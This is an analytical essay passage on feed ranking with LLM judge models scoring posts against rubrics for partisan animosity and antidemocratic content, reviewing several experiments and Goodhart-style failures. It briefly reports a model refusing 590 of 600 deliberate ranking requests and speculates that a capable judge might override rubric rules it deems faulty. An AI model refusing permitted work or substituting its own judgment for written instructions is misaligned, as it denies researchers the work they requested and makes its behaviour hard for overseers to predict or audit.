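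Jia and colleagues suggest balancing several values instead of pursuing one. Suppose a platform adds a second rubric that rewards political participation. The angry defender of the election would gain from it, but so would someone who made up the same accusation and wrote it in the same tone. The two posts would keep their relative order. To raise only the defender's post, the second rubric would need a criterion for injustice, and a model would have to apply it in disputes where the two sides disagree about whether there was an injustice.

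### Can better wording fix it?

One reply is that people can see these faults and correct them. Jia and colleagues say they aim to make the values in a feed "explicit and tuneable". They expect others to refine the coding scheme, and write that their work doesn't depend on its exact form. The reply is strong, because anyone can find the missing rules by reading the prompts, without access to a platform's data. The 200 test posts were much less useful for finding them, because the coders saw hardly any support for undemocratic practices in those posts.

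The 2024 prompts show that rewording can help. They drop name-calling and emotion from the criteria, so the angry condemnation no longer counts as support for undemocratic practices or violence and no longer scores far above the calm post. They also use yes-or-no answers, so a rule covers every combination of factors.

The broad wording that remains in the prompts for social distance and biased evaluation may still matter. These two factors and partisan animosity were the most common in the political posts on participants' feeds. Political posts on X may really show these factors that often, but such broad criteria would produce the same pattern.

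A more thorough repair of the 2023 version shows how far wording alone can go. Suppose a designer made these changes:

- Emotion counts only towards partisan animosity.
- The factor for damaging events disappears.
- Any support for undemocratic practices, violence or undemocratic candidates gets a 3, and a post without such support gets a 1.
- Where only one factor remains for an attitude, its presence gets a 2.

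The calm call to overturn the election would then score 13 and the angry condemnation 14. This change removes nearly all of the gap, and each rating can now be defended on its own. But the post defending the election still ranks below the one calling to overturn it, because name-calling counts towards four attitudes.

To reverse the order, the designer would have to remove name-calling from more of the criteria or give extra weight to the attitudes about elections and violence. Sorting by the highest single rating would not reverse it, since both posts have a 3. Extra weight seems the natural choice, but the eight definitions don't include weights. Someone has to decide how many insults are as bad as one call to overturn an election, and people who agree on every definition could still choose different numbers.

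### Do the errors average out?

Another reply is that a ranking can do good on average even if it misjudges some posts. Jia and colleagues make a limited form of this argument about the two rarest attitudes, for which they found that GPT-4's errors had little effect on the overall order. No method of rating thousands of posts will get them all right, and people have to accept some mistakes in most public policies.

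Averaging many measurements cancels out random errors but not systematic ones. Jacobs and Wallach use the example of measuring someone's height many times with a ruler. Some readings will be too high and some too low, but if the ruler isn't biased, their average approaches the true height. On dating websites, men exaggerate their height more often than women do, and by more, so collecting more profiles makes the average more precise but doesn't remove the error. Chehbouni and colleagues make the same distinction, treating random errors as a problem of reliability and systematic errors as one of validity.

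The errors in the 2023 rubric are systematic. They tend to be high for angry posts and low for calm ones, whatever the content, whereas the earlier calculation with s = h + e assumed that the error in a post's score varied independently of its harm. Someone who regularly writes in anger about real abuses will repeatedly lose reach, without errors in their favor to make up for it.

The average effect on readers could still be good. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 political posts are needlessly hostile, 40 are angry for good reason, and five calmly propose discarding an election. A rubric that demotes the first two groups and leaves the third alone mishandles 45 posts. An experiment measuring readers' warmth towards the other party could find a real benefit, because its result would mostly reflect the 300 hostile posts. The result would probably be much the same if the rubric had handled the other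 45 correctly, so the experiment could support using the ranking without showing that these errors were acceptable.

The reply also works only for the outcome that researchers average. In the first experiment by Jia and colleagues, none of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices, which the researchers note had been hard to change with short treatments before. The posts in the experiment also contained almost no support for such practices, so a ranking had little to remove, and the experiment could hardly have shown whether the missing rules mattered.

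## What does the judge model add to the wording?

To apply a rubric, the judge model has to determine what counts as name-calling, whether a joke is hostile and what to do when no rule applies. Its interpretation becomes part of the goal, so two platforms could use the same published rubric with different judge models and show their users different feeds.

The gap between a post's score and its real harm has two parts:

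M − h = (M − R) + (R − h)

Here h is the post's harm, R is the score from applying the rubric exactly as written, and M is the model's score. R − h is the error in the rubric's wording, and M − R is the error in the model's reading of it. Where the rubric is vague or has a gap, R has no single value, and the model's reading is the only rule.

### How closely GPT-4 followed the coders

Jia and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023 on the 200 posts they had kept for the final check. Spearman's rho, which measures how similarly two raters order the same posts, was .75 for the total score (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Krippendorff's alpha was .78, compared with .895 between the two human coders. GPT-4's total differed from the coders' by an average of 1.2 points on the scale from 8 to 24. These were good results for a model with no training on the task, though GPT-4 is now several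 generations old.

Agreement on the separate attitudes varied much more. The table gives alpha for each attitude. The coders' figures come from the full set of posts, and the models' figures come from the 200 test posts.

| Attitude | Coders with each other | GPT-4 with coders | GPT-3.5 with coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | .889 | .806 | .694 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | .798 | −.093 | −.003 |
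| Support for partisan violence | .697 | .730 | .356 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | .798 | .321 | .039 |
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | .810 | .689 | .621 |
| Social distrust | .775 | .608 | .628 |
| Social distance | .807 | .685 | .637 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | .756 | .507 | .737 |
| Total score | .895 | .778 | .761 |

An alpha of −.093 means that GPT-4 and the coders agreed slightly less often than expected by chance, even though they gave the same rating to 72.5% of the posts. They disagreed on 55 of 200 posts, or 27.5%. The coders rated almost every post a 1, and GPT-4 gave a 1 to about 145 posts. Two ratings drawn at random from the combined ratings would disagree about 25% of the time, so alpha is roughly 1 − 27.5/25, or −.10.

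A program that gave every post a 1 without reading it would have matched the coders on 99% of posts, a much higher rate than either model's. The test included so few examples of support for undemocratic practices that it could hardly show whether a model recognizes such support.

### Equal totals, different parts

GPT-3.5 rated the same posts with the same prompts, and its total scores agreed with the coders' about as well as GPT-4's did. Its average error was slightly smaller, at 1.1 points. But it was much worse than GPT-4 on partisan violence (an alpha of .36 against .73) and much better on biased evaluation of facts (.74 against .51). On biased evaluation, GPT-3.5 matched the coders' rating for 79% of the posts, and GPT-4 for only 56%.

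Totals can hide such differences because errors on one attitude offset errors on another. Suppose the coders give a post a 3 for partisan violence and a 1 for biased facts. If the judge model reverses those scores, it misses a call for violence but still gets the correct total. Giving extra weight to violence is one way to repair the 2023 rubric, and it would make this mistake matter much more.

Two judges can agree equally well with the coders without agreeing closely with each other. If each correlates with the coders at about .75, their correlation with each other could be anywhere from about .14 to 1. The correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is probably towards the top of that range, since the same company built both, but the published figures only compare each model with the coders.

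Newer models also make different mistakes at the same level of agreement. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' labels with human labels on whether YouTube videos were conspiratorial or extremist. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does. The last two columns are calculated from the precision and recall reported in the paper.

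| Judge model | Kappa with human labels | Found, of every 100 problematic videos | Harmless videos flagged in the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | .41 | 88 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | .42 | 57 | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .44 | 69 | 34 |

A platform that demoted every flagged video would demote 142 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 78 with Claude Sonnet 5. The kappas alone would give no reason to expect this difference.

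### One prompt, three rankings

The main part of the study by Ghasemian and colleagues put a social goal into a ranking prompt. The researchers used YouTube viewing histories of American adults, recorded in 2021 and 2022. Automated accounts had replayed these histories and collected up to 30 videos that YouTube recommended after each one. The researchers kept 9,848 sessions with much political material, from 97 people. For each session, a model received short summaries of the last ten videos the person had watched and of the 30 candidates, then reordered the candidates. The study measures rankings and not attitudes, because nobody watched the reordered lists.

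One prompt asked only for videos that fit the viewer's history. The other added a social objective, telling the model to include ideologically diverse viewpoints "whenever possible", not to promote conspiratorial or extremist content, and to diversify only across "legitimate and fact-based viewpoints". It didn't define "legitimate". The same two prompts went to GPT-4o-mini, the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol, and Qwen3.8, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

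The results below cover the 5,965 sessions in which the viewer's history leaned right, because the left-leaning sessions were too few for stable estimates. Each figure is the probability that a video of the named kind ranks above one that isn't, so .50 means no preference.

| Kind of video | Prompt | YouTube's own order | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiratorial or extremist | Personalization only | .48 | .61 | .50 | .62 |
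| Conspiratorial or extremist | With social objective | .48 | .43 | .24 | .29 |
| Shares the viewer's leaning | Personalization only | .50 | .59 | .64 | .71 |
| Shares the viewer's leaning | With social objective | .50 | .46 | .41 | .46 |

With all three models, the social objective placed problematic videos lower than YouTube had, but how much lower depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o-mini moved them down a little, and Sol moved them down a long way.

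One likely reason is that the prompt doesn't specify how much relevance to give up for the social objective. A designer who subtracts λ times a rubric score chooses λ and can publish it, but here the tradeoff was left to each model and can't be looked up. All three models gave up some relevance. Under this prompt, videos on the viewer's main topics outranked others 54% to 55% of the time, compared with 57% to 61% under the personalization prompt and 51% in YouTube's own order.

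Asking for diverse viewpoints had less effect. The top ten videos covered a wider ideological range than under the personalization prompt, but the range was not detectably wider than that of YouTube's own top ten.

GPT-4o-mini also supplied the labels for problematic videos in these results, and human raters disagreed with its label on about 38% of the videos it flagged. Sol's .24 therefore partly measures its agreement with GPT-4o-mini about which videos are extreme. Yet GPT-4o-mini itself demoted these videos least. This may be partly because it labelled them from transcripts but ranked them from summaries. A model may also give little weight in a ranking to something it can identify when asked.

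The personalization prompt shows the model's contribution most clearly because it doesn't mention extremism. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 moved problematic videos up for these viewers, while Sol left them roughly where YouTube had ranked them. The researchers suspect that restrictions built into Sol explain the difference, but they couldn't observe them.

### When topic and party conflict

Viewers who watch conservative videos about immigration usually get candidate videos that match on both topic and party, so their sessions can't show whether a model ranks by topic or by party. Ghasemian and colleagues separated the two with artificial histories, each on one topic and entirely from the far left or the far right. Some candidate videos covered the same topic from the opposite side, and others took the same side on a different topic. These tests used the personalization prompt, which doesn't mention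 party, without the social objective.

On abortion and immigration, all three models favoured topic over side. A video that was on the viewer's topic but argued the other side outranked one on another topic at least 71% of the time. On elections, however, all three models favoured videos from the same side after far-right histories. After far-left histories, GPT-4o-mini again favoured the same side, Sol favoured the same topic, and Qwen3.8 showed little preference.

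The researchers attribute this to election videos also discussing the economy, abortion and immigration, which makes topic a weaker signal. The difference between far-left and far-right histories could come from the particular videos in the test, so it is not good evidence of a political slant in the models. Still, a designer could not have predicted from the prompt that the models would follow party on one subject and topic on another.

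In a second artificial test, every candidate video covered the viewer's topic and only the political side varied. All three models moved videos from the viewer's side up and those from the opposing side down. Qwen3.8 generally sorted by party more strongly than GPT-4o-mini did.

The researchers also tried a prompt that explicitly asked for videos matching the viewer's party. Sol declined 590 of the 600 requests, so a feed built on that prompt would have had almost no rankings. If a judge model similarly refused to score threatening posts, a feed would lack scores for some of the posts its designers most wanted to catch.

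### Which posts does a judge misread?

Much of the evidence on bias in judge models concerns hate speech, which only partly overlaps with partisan hostility. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) describes tests with sentences that were identical except for the group they attacked. Models recognized attacks on other groups but classed the same slurs against women as "personal dislike", which accounted for 22 of the 30 sentences that one model missed. Adding a definition of hate speech that didn't mention immigrants caused one model to stop counting attacks on them.

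That second result matters for rubrics that give examples. The 2023 prompt for undemocratic practices lists actions such as closing polling stations and attacking the courts, but it doesn't mention postponing an election. A person would probably read the list as examples, but a model might treat it as complete.

Other comparisons also find differences between groups. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models on hate speech against ten groups. On a measure where .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models averaged .69 for attacks on LGBTQ+ people and .57 for attacks on women.

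Errors can also hurt the people a rule should protect. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that Perspective, a toxic-language classifier, correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. Detectors wrongly flagged a sentence that began "Gay people are awesome". Perspective doesn't read a written rubric, so a modern judge model may well do better on such texts. Audits cited in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* found that commercial moderation systems also flag too many reclaimed slurs, meaning slurs that members of a group use about themselves.

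Dialect and irony could cause similar problems, though there is less evidence of this for rubric-based judges. Jia and colleagues warn that a model that poorly understands how a community expresses feeling may miss that community's antidemocratic posts. It could also score friendly teasing as name-calling.

For a rubric about party hostility, the most worrying possibility is a judge that treats one party's insults as worse than the other's. The overall agreement figures could easily fail to show this bias. Suppose a judge's only error is to score one party's posts a point too high and the other's a point too low. Suppose also that the parties post equally often and are equally hostile, and that each party's true totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. The judge's scores would still correlate with the true ones at .97, but a post from the party scored too high would rank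 below one from the other party about 64% of the time, instead of 50%. Swapping the party names in otherwise identical posts would test for this bias more directly.

Instructions outside the rubric also affect the model's labels. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) compared four models told to adopt different personality types before classifying hate speech. Both the choice of model and the personality changed the labels, often by a lot, even with the models' random variation switched off. Jia and colleagues left some random variation on for GPT-4, so the same post could get a different rating if the model rated it again.

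The form of the question can also change the model's answer. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) used OLMo 2 32B, an openly available model, to judge replies that argue against hate. For the relevance of replies defending LGBTQ+ people, the model's agreement with human raters (kappa) was .056 when it scored each reply alone. Agreement rose to .406 when the model compared two replies to the same post, but was .130 when it compared replies to different posts. Feed ranking has to compare posts about different things, so the higher figure may not apply to it.

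### When the provider replaces the model

Companies that supply language models regularly update and retire them, so a platform that rents its judge may have to switch. The goal then changes even though the rubric's text stays the same. In the comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, for example, switching to GPT-4 would barely have changed the average match with the coders, but the judge would have become better at recognizing support for violence and further from the coders on biased facts. With the social objective in the YouTube study, replacing GPT-4o-mini with Sol would have pushed problematic videos much further down with the same prompt.

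A cut-off can magnify a small change in how often the judge answers yes. Piccardi and colleagues demoted political posts that received at least four yeses out of eight. If the eight answers were independent and each had a 30% chance of being yes, about 19% of the posts would reach four. If a new model raised that chance to 35%, about 29% would, so demotions would rise by half. Real answers tend to cluster, which would change these figures, but designers would still need to recheck the cut-off for each new judge.

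A sensible check before switching models is to run the old and new ones on the same posts and compare the results for each attitude and each demoted post, as well as the totals. Jia and colleagues recommend close monitoring in any real deployment, partly because a model's alignment with current societal values may shift over time.

Keeping one model forever would avoid this problem, but the posts it judges would still change. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* found that hate speech detectors did worse on text written by GPT-4 and GPT-5 than on text written by GPT-3.5. As more people write posts with newer models, an old judge could become less accurate.

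### What can a better model repair?

Suppose someone posts: "What patriots! They've closed every polling station on our side of town. I could weep with gratitude." A weak judge model may take this as praise and record support for undemocratic practices, while a better one recognizes the sarcasm. This makes M − R in the earlier equation smaller, and better models should keep shrinking it.

Under the 2023 rubric, however, the better judge still has to give the post a 2 for undemocratic practices because the post contains emotion, so R − h is unchanged. Better reading can even make the result worse, since a careless judge might have missed the emotion and given the post the 1 it deserves. This may be why GPT-4 matched the coders less often than GPT-3.5 on undemocratic practices, though GPT-3.5 may simply have made different mistakes.

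A very capable model might instead work out what the designers meant and ignore the faulty rule, as the human coders seem to have done. This would often improve the ranking, but it would also make the published rubric a poor guide to what the feed does, because the model would be deciding which rules to follow. Sol, for example, didn't promote extreme videos when the prompt failed to forbid them, but it also refused an instruction that the researchers had given on purpose. People who want the goal written down so that they can argue about it have reason to prefer a judge that follows the text even where it is faulty, and then to correct the text.

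### Whose reading counts as correct?

GPT-4 agreed fairly closely with the two researchers who wrote the coding scheme (alpha = .78), but this agreement does not show that they or GPT-4 had measured a threat to democracy.

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built classifiers for 78 values that people might want in a feed, and checked a sample of 12 against the average rating of five annotators. On a scale from 0 to 2, the model's average error was 0.45. Individual annotators differed from the average of the other four by 0.61, so the model was closer to the typical reading than a single person was.

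But averaging also removes disagreement that may be informative. If three annotators see no hostility in a post and two recognize a coded insult, the ratings might be 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The average is 0.4, which rounds to 0, so a judge model that rates the post 1 because of the insult gets a lower score. If those two annotators belong to the group the insult targets, they may well be the ones who understood the post.

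The human labels in the YouTube study were uncertain too. The two annotators agreed with each other on problematic videos at a kappa of only .44 before a third person settled their disputes. The three judge models agreed with the settled labels about as well as the annotators had agreed with each other. A model could raise its score by reading more carefully, but where the annotators disagreed about what "extremist" should mean, it could raise its score only by adopting the third person's view. Similarly, a judge with perfect agreement in 2023 would have reproduced two researchers' predictions about how posts affect readers, which can only be tested with readers.

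## Did the ranking change what it was meant to change?

In three sets of experiments, people felt slightly warmer towards the other political party after researchers changed their feeds. None of the three showed that people became more committed to democratic rules or less tolerant of political violence. Whether the rankings succeeded therefore depends on whether warmth was the goal or only a proxy for the goal.

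### Five degrees in a mock feed

Jia and colleagues ran their first experiment in March 2023 with 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans. Most participants spent about seven minutes reading 60 political posts on a mock social network called PolitiFeed, then answered a survey. One group answered the survey without seeing a feed. The main question was a feeling thermometer, on which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100. The researchers reversed each person's rating of the other party, so a higher number means more animosity.

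People whose feed put the most antidemocratic posts at the bottom showed about five degrees less animosity than people whose feed put the most popular posts first. The effect size, d, was .25, meaning the averages differed by a quarter of the typical spread between individuals. In a randomly chosen pair with one person from each group, the person with the downranked feed would show less animosity about 57% of the time.

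On its own, this experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the feeds had no effect, was .02. Researchers who compare many groups usually correct their p-values, because some differences will appear by chance. Jia and colleagues say they did this, but their p-value matches an uncorrected test. They compared 21 pairs of conditions, and correcting for all of them would raise the p-value to about .4.

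The replication in June 2023 is better evidence. It compared only three feeds, used 558 new participants and again found a d of .25, this time with GPT-4 scoring the posts. The p-value was .036, which seems to include the correction.

Participants in the first experiment also said whether they supported undemocratic practices by their own party: closing polling stations in the other side's areas, ignoring unfavourable rulings by the other side's judges, prosecuting journalists who accuse its politicians without revealing sources, and refusing to accept lost elections. No feed detectably changed the answers. Average support was already low, at 15.6 out of 100, and with about 190 people per feed, the experiment could reliably detect only a fall of about five points or more, a third of the average. The replication measured only animosity, so the GPT-4-scored feed's effect on support for undemocratic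 practices was not tested.

### Two degrees on X

Piccardi and colleagues tested the idea on people's own feeds in 2024. After three days of normal use, their software reranked X for seven days. Participants whose feeds demoted AAPA posts saw 91% fewer of them than a control group and ended the study 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.15 to 4.06. In a parallel experiment, participants who saw 23% more AAPA posts than their control group ended up 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval of 0.17 to 4.79.

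These figures come from the 2024 preprint. They fit what others report from the version in *Science*. Northeastern University rounds that version's figures to two degrees in each direction.

The effect was less than half as large as in the mock feed. One likely reason is that every post on PolitiFeed was political, compared with about a third of the posts participants saw on X. Even a third is unusually high, because Piccardi and colleagues screened out people who saw little politics. Jia and colleagues cite estimates that 6% of posts on Twitter and 2% on Facebook are political, so the same ranking might have less effect on an average user.

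The two parallel experiments also show the direction of the effect but leave it unclear how much a given amount of demotion warms people's feelings, so they offer a platform little help in choosing how heavily to penalize hostile posts. Removing nine-tenths of the AAPA posts warmed feelings about as much as adding a quarter more cooled them. If the effect were proportional to exposure, the extra posts should have cooled feelings by only about half a degree. The confidence interval just includes that figure, so the mismatch may be due to chance. The added posts also matched each participant's own politics, which may have given them a stronger effect than the AAPA posts already in the feed.

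Still, the result is encouraging for rubrics. Researchers working with Meta had already tried showing people posts in chronological order, removing reshared posts and demoting like-minded sources, and found no effect on polarization. Those changes altered the amount of hostile content only indirectly. Piccardi and colleagues instead used a language model to rank posts by their content, and participants' feelings changed.

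### Six months on three platforms

The longest test used other rankings. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed the feeds of people on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. Their 9,386 participants got either the platform's usual ranking or one of five alternatives:

- **Uprank Bridging** promoted posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and reasoning.
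- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also demoted qualities such as insults and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations about a party, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for African Americans.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value.
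- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 news outlets with a range of political leanings.

None of the five rankings used the AAPA rubric, so the study is better evidence on whether changing a feed can improve relations between the parties than on that rubric's wording. The second ranking is the most similar to the rubric because it demotes hostile language. Its designers had also planned to reward nuance, but they dropped that classifier because it mostly picked up the length of a comment.

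Across all five rankings, an index of polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combined thermometer ratings with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues call this similar to the 2.1 degrees Piccardi and colleagues reported on X, but the X figure covers only warmth towards the other party. Part of the narrowing in the longer study came from people cooling towards their own side.

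Someone who rates their own party at 80 and the other at 20 has a gap of 60. The gap falls to 50 if the second rating rises to 30, but also if the first falls to 70 and the second stays the same. A ranking system rewarded for closing the gap could therefore learn to make people think less of their own party, leaving them with a low opinion of both.

The study's public registration (Beknazar-Yuzbashev 2024, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) lists support for partisan violence and polarization among the primary outcomes. Participants answered survey questions about when it was acceptable to send threatening messages to the other party's leaders and how far violence was justified in advancing political goals. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on these answers or on empathy with the other party. General trust in people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

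People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of questions that included whether they had seen something that affected them negatively or was bad for the world. The decline came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts people didn't follow, which may have displaced posts they wanted to see. The ranking that demoted toxic posts reduced polarization about as much as Add News did and had no significant effect on experience, so reducing polarization doesn't seem to require making the experience worse.

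These effects are small. The software worked only on desktop computers, although people mostly use social media on their phones. The final survey had 3,739 respondents, and the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups. However, they tested ten primary outcomes. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one p-value below .05. The polarization result is easier to believe because the experiment on X had already found a change in the same direction.

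### Is warmth the goal?

Jia and colleagues call partisan animosity a key outcome for a healthy democracy, and Stray and colleagues list ways in which polarization damages democratic government. Both treat a better thermometer reading as good news for more than people's feelings. Their reasoning can be set out like this:

1. Hostility between the parties harms democracy.
2. The feeling thermometer measures that hostility.
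3. Therefore, a ranking that raises warmth protects democracy.

The first premise has respectable support. Stray and colleagues write that affective polarization (dislike between supporters of rival parties) weakens support for democratic norms and can lead to violence. They cite *How affective polarization undermines support for democratic norms* (Kingzette and colleagues, 2021), among other work. But they acknowledge in a footnote that other scholars have found limited evidence of such a link, citing *Does affective polarization undermine democratic norms or accountability? Maybe not* (Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, 2023).

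The disagreement is mainly about whether disliking the other party makes people more willing to bend democratic norms. Surveys can show that the people who most dislike the other party are also the most willing to do this, but something else could produce both attitudes, such as fear of what the other party would do in power. Broockman and colleagues therefore changed people's feelings experimentally and found no effects on their politics, including their support for democratic norms.

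Voelkel and colleagues reached a similar result in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes* (2023). In experiments with more than 8,000 people, they tested three treatments already known to reduce dislike of the other party. The treatments again reduced this dislike, but the researchers found no convincing evidence that they reduced support for undemocratic candidates or partisan violence. In the 2024 megastudy behind the AAPA rubric, at least 17 of the 25 treatments also reduced animosity without detectably reducing support for undemocratic practices.

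Conversely, Jia and colleagues describe an experiment by Druckman and colleagues (2023) in which correcting American legislators' misperceptions of the other party reduced their support for undemocratic practices but had only a marginally significant effect on their animosity. If legislators bend the rules because they expect their opponents to do so first, correcting that expectation could change their behaviour without making them like the other party more.

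In the PolitiFeed data, Democrats showed more animosity than Republicans (77.4 against 70.2), but Republicans showed more support for undemocratic practices (20.5 against 12.7). A designer who looked only at the animosity scores would therefore have misjudged which party supported undemocratic practices more. These figures come from one online sample, and they don't rule out a link between the two attitudes within each party.

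### What the null results can't show

The feed experiments were too small to test the first premise, so they don't count as further evidence against it, even though they changed feelings and not democratic attitudes. Suppose that an increase of one standard deviation in hostility causes an increase of 0.3 standard deviations in support for undemocratic practices. The mock feed's effect of 0.25 would then have reduced that support by 0.075. To have a good chance of detecting a reduction that small, Jia and colleagues would have needed about 2,800 people per feed.

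The same problem affects the six-month study. If its effect of 0.027 carried over to support for violence at the same rate, that support would fall by about 0.008 standard deviations. The study could only just detect the larger effect, so it had almost no chance of detecting the smaller one. The case against the premise therefore rests mostly on the experiments that Voelkel, Broockman and their colleagues designed to test it.

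Defenders of the premise have two plausible replies to those experiments. The first is that the experiments were short. People might answer a thermometer question differently within minutes but take years to change their minds about courts and elections, especially if their friends and favourite politicians have not changed. The second is that hostility may cause harm at particular moments, which a survey in an ordinary week would miss. A voter can sincerely say in a survey that losing parties should concede, then make an exception when a leader they trust claims that the side they hate has cheated. But both replies make the premise harder to test, and a two-degree change isn't evidence for either.

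A third reply is that reducing hostility between parties is worthwhile even if it makes elections no safer, because hostility is unpleasant and strains families and workplaces. The rise in general trust fits this view, as does the megastudy's finding that distrust tended to fall along with animosity. This seems to me the best defence of the existing results, but it requires a more modest name for the objective, because "better relations between citizens" is a much smaller goal than "protecting democracy".

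### What does the thermometer record?

The second premise is partly true. People report their feelings directly on the thermometer, and their answers shifted as expected when Piccardi and colleagues reduced or increased hostile content. But partisan animosity also includes thoughts and behaviour, and a thermometer doesn't measure whether someone would hire, help or shout at a supporter of the other party. Stray and colleagues collected their participants' posts and comments and plan to report separately on how toxic the posts were, which would be some evidence about behaviour.

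The question also doesn't specify which "Democrats" or "Republicans" to rate, so one person may rate their neighbours while another rates members of Congress. A feed with fewer insults from politicians could raise the second person's rating without changing how either person treats their neighbours.

The thermometer may also pick up a passing mood. In short surveys that Piccardi and colleagues placed inside the feed, participants who saw fewer AAPA posts reported less anger (by 5.05 points out of 100), less sadness (by 3.68), and more warmth towards the other party (by 3.24 degrees). After the experiment, the differences in emotion were no longer significant, but 2.11 degrees of extra warmth remained, so mood probably isn't the whole explanation. But the final survey came only a day after the reranking ended, so it can't show whether the warmth lasted.

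Readings also drift for other reasons. In March 2023, people who saw the popularity-ranked feed on PolitiFeed averaged 78.7 on animosity. In June, a new group with the same feed averaged 74.8. Some of this difference may be chance, but Jia and colleagues noticed a general fall and suspected that the January posts were out of date. The drift doesn't undermine the comparisons between feeds, because the researchers assigned people to them at random and at the same time. But it does suggest caution about the popular practice of converting these results into years of rising polarization. Piccardi and colleagues equate their 2.11 degrees with three years, and Stray and colleagues equate their 1.5 with two and a half. A week of altered browsing can change thermometer readings as much as three years of national change without being equally lasting or important.

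Finally, the thermometer doesn't record people's reasons for their ratings. A rating of 10 may come from prejudice, or from having watched the other party try to discard an election. So even if hostility harms democracy and the thermometer measures it well, a ranking that raises warmth doesn't necessarily help democracy. It could raise warmth by hiding news of that attempt, so that fewer voters are angry because fewer know that democracy needs defending.

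### The lowest animosity came without a feed

The first PolitiFeed experiment compared seven conditions, and the results show what optimizing this measure might lead to. The last column gives the difference that Jia and colleagues estimated after accounting for party.

| What participants saw | Average animosity | Difference from engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|
| No feed | 70.1 | −8.1 |
| Antidemocratic posts at the bottom | 73.3 | −5.0 |
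| Chronological order | 73.6 | −4.8 |
| Antidemocratic posts replaced | 74.4 | −4.5 |
| Antidemocratic posts behind a warning | 75.0 | −3.2 |
| Balance of liberal and conservative posts | 77.5 | −1.0 |
| Engagement ranking | 78.7 | – |

Engagement ranking raised animosity by about eight degrees compared with seeing nothing. Downranking prevented about five degrees of that increase, and chronological order prevented almost as much without a rubric, a judge model or a decision about what counts as antidemocratic. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that engagement ranking may be the greatest risk. They add that platforms may want a method that lets them keep control of the order.

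Chronological order seems unlikely to do as well on a real platform, since it had no effect on polarization in the experiments with Meta. The engagement feed in the laboratory was also cruder than a real one. It weighted likes, shares, comments and other reactions equally and gave everyone the same popular posts, whereas a platform predicts what each user will do. Some of the five degrees may therefore come from the comparison with an unusually bad feed. This is one reason to give more weight to the result from X, where the control group kept its normal ranking.

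The first row shows the more serious problem with using the thermometer as an objective. People who saw no posts had the lowest animosity. The gap between them and the downranking group was about three degrees, which could be chance (p = .19), but nothing in the results suggests that any selection of political posts did better than none. If a system's only objective were to lower animosity, and it could choose what to show, these results would favor showing no political posts.

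A feed that hid all political posts could reduce voters' anger at the other party, but its designers wouldn't want that result, because those voters might also miss the news that their polling station had moved. A measure of anger can't distinguish people who have come to respect their opponents from people who have stopped paying attention to politics.

There are two reasons to doubt that a real system would go this far. First, the experiment didn't test a feed without politics, since the no-feed group saw no posts at all. More importantly, Add News reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations while putting more public affairs into people's feeds. The average political post may raise animosity even though some kinds lower it, in which case an optimizer would do best to find the kinds that lower it. But even this ranking didn't detectably improve participants' scores on a quiz about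 recent events.

A designer can prevent a feed with no political posts by requiring a minimum share of them. Diverse Approval, for example, added political posts whenever they made up less than 15% of a batch. A rule like this guarantees the quantity of political posts but not their value. If the rest of the objective still rewards low animosity, it favors filling the 15% with posts about uncontroversial events such as ribbon cuttings.

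### Four ways for the measure to fail

The empty feed is one example of Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from its goal. Each could happen in feed ranking, but researchers have seen only some of them there.

**Regressional** failure comes from noise. Picking the highest scorers on an imperfect measure favours those whose scores were inflated by error. A platform might run the five rankings from the six-month study and adopt the one that reduced polarization most, which was Add News at 0.044. Suppose all five had the same effect, the pooled figure of 0.027, and each estimate had a standard error of about 0.02. The best of the five would look about 0.02 better than it was, which is enough to explain its whole lead. Nobody has repeated the experiment to see how much of the lead remains. This kind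 of failure has certainly happened in ranking posts, since any feed sorted by GPT-4's scores favours posts whose hostility GPT-4 underrated. The harm seems to have been small, because the replication found nearly the same effect with GPT-4's scores as with human ones (.25 and .27).

**Extremal** failure happens when optimization pushes a measure beyond the range in which it was a good guide. Among ordinary political feeds, the one that provokes less animosity may well be healthier, but that relationship breaks down at the extreme, a feed with no politics. This failure is still a prediction. The no-feed group shows why a system might move toward that extreme, but every experiment so far has used a fixed ranking rule rather than letting a system search for the lowest measured animosity.

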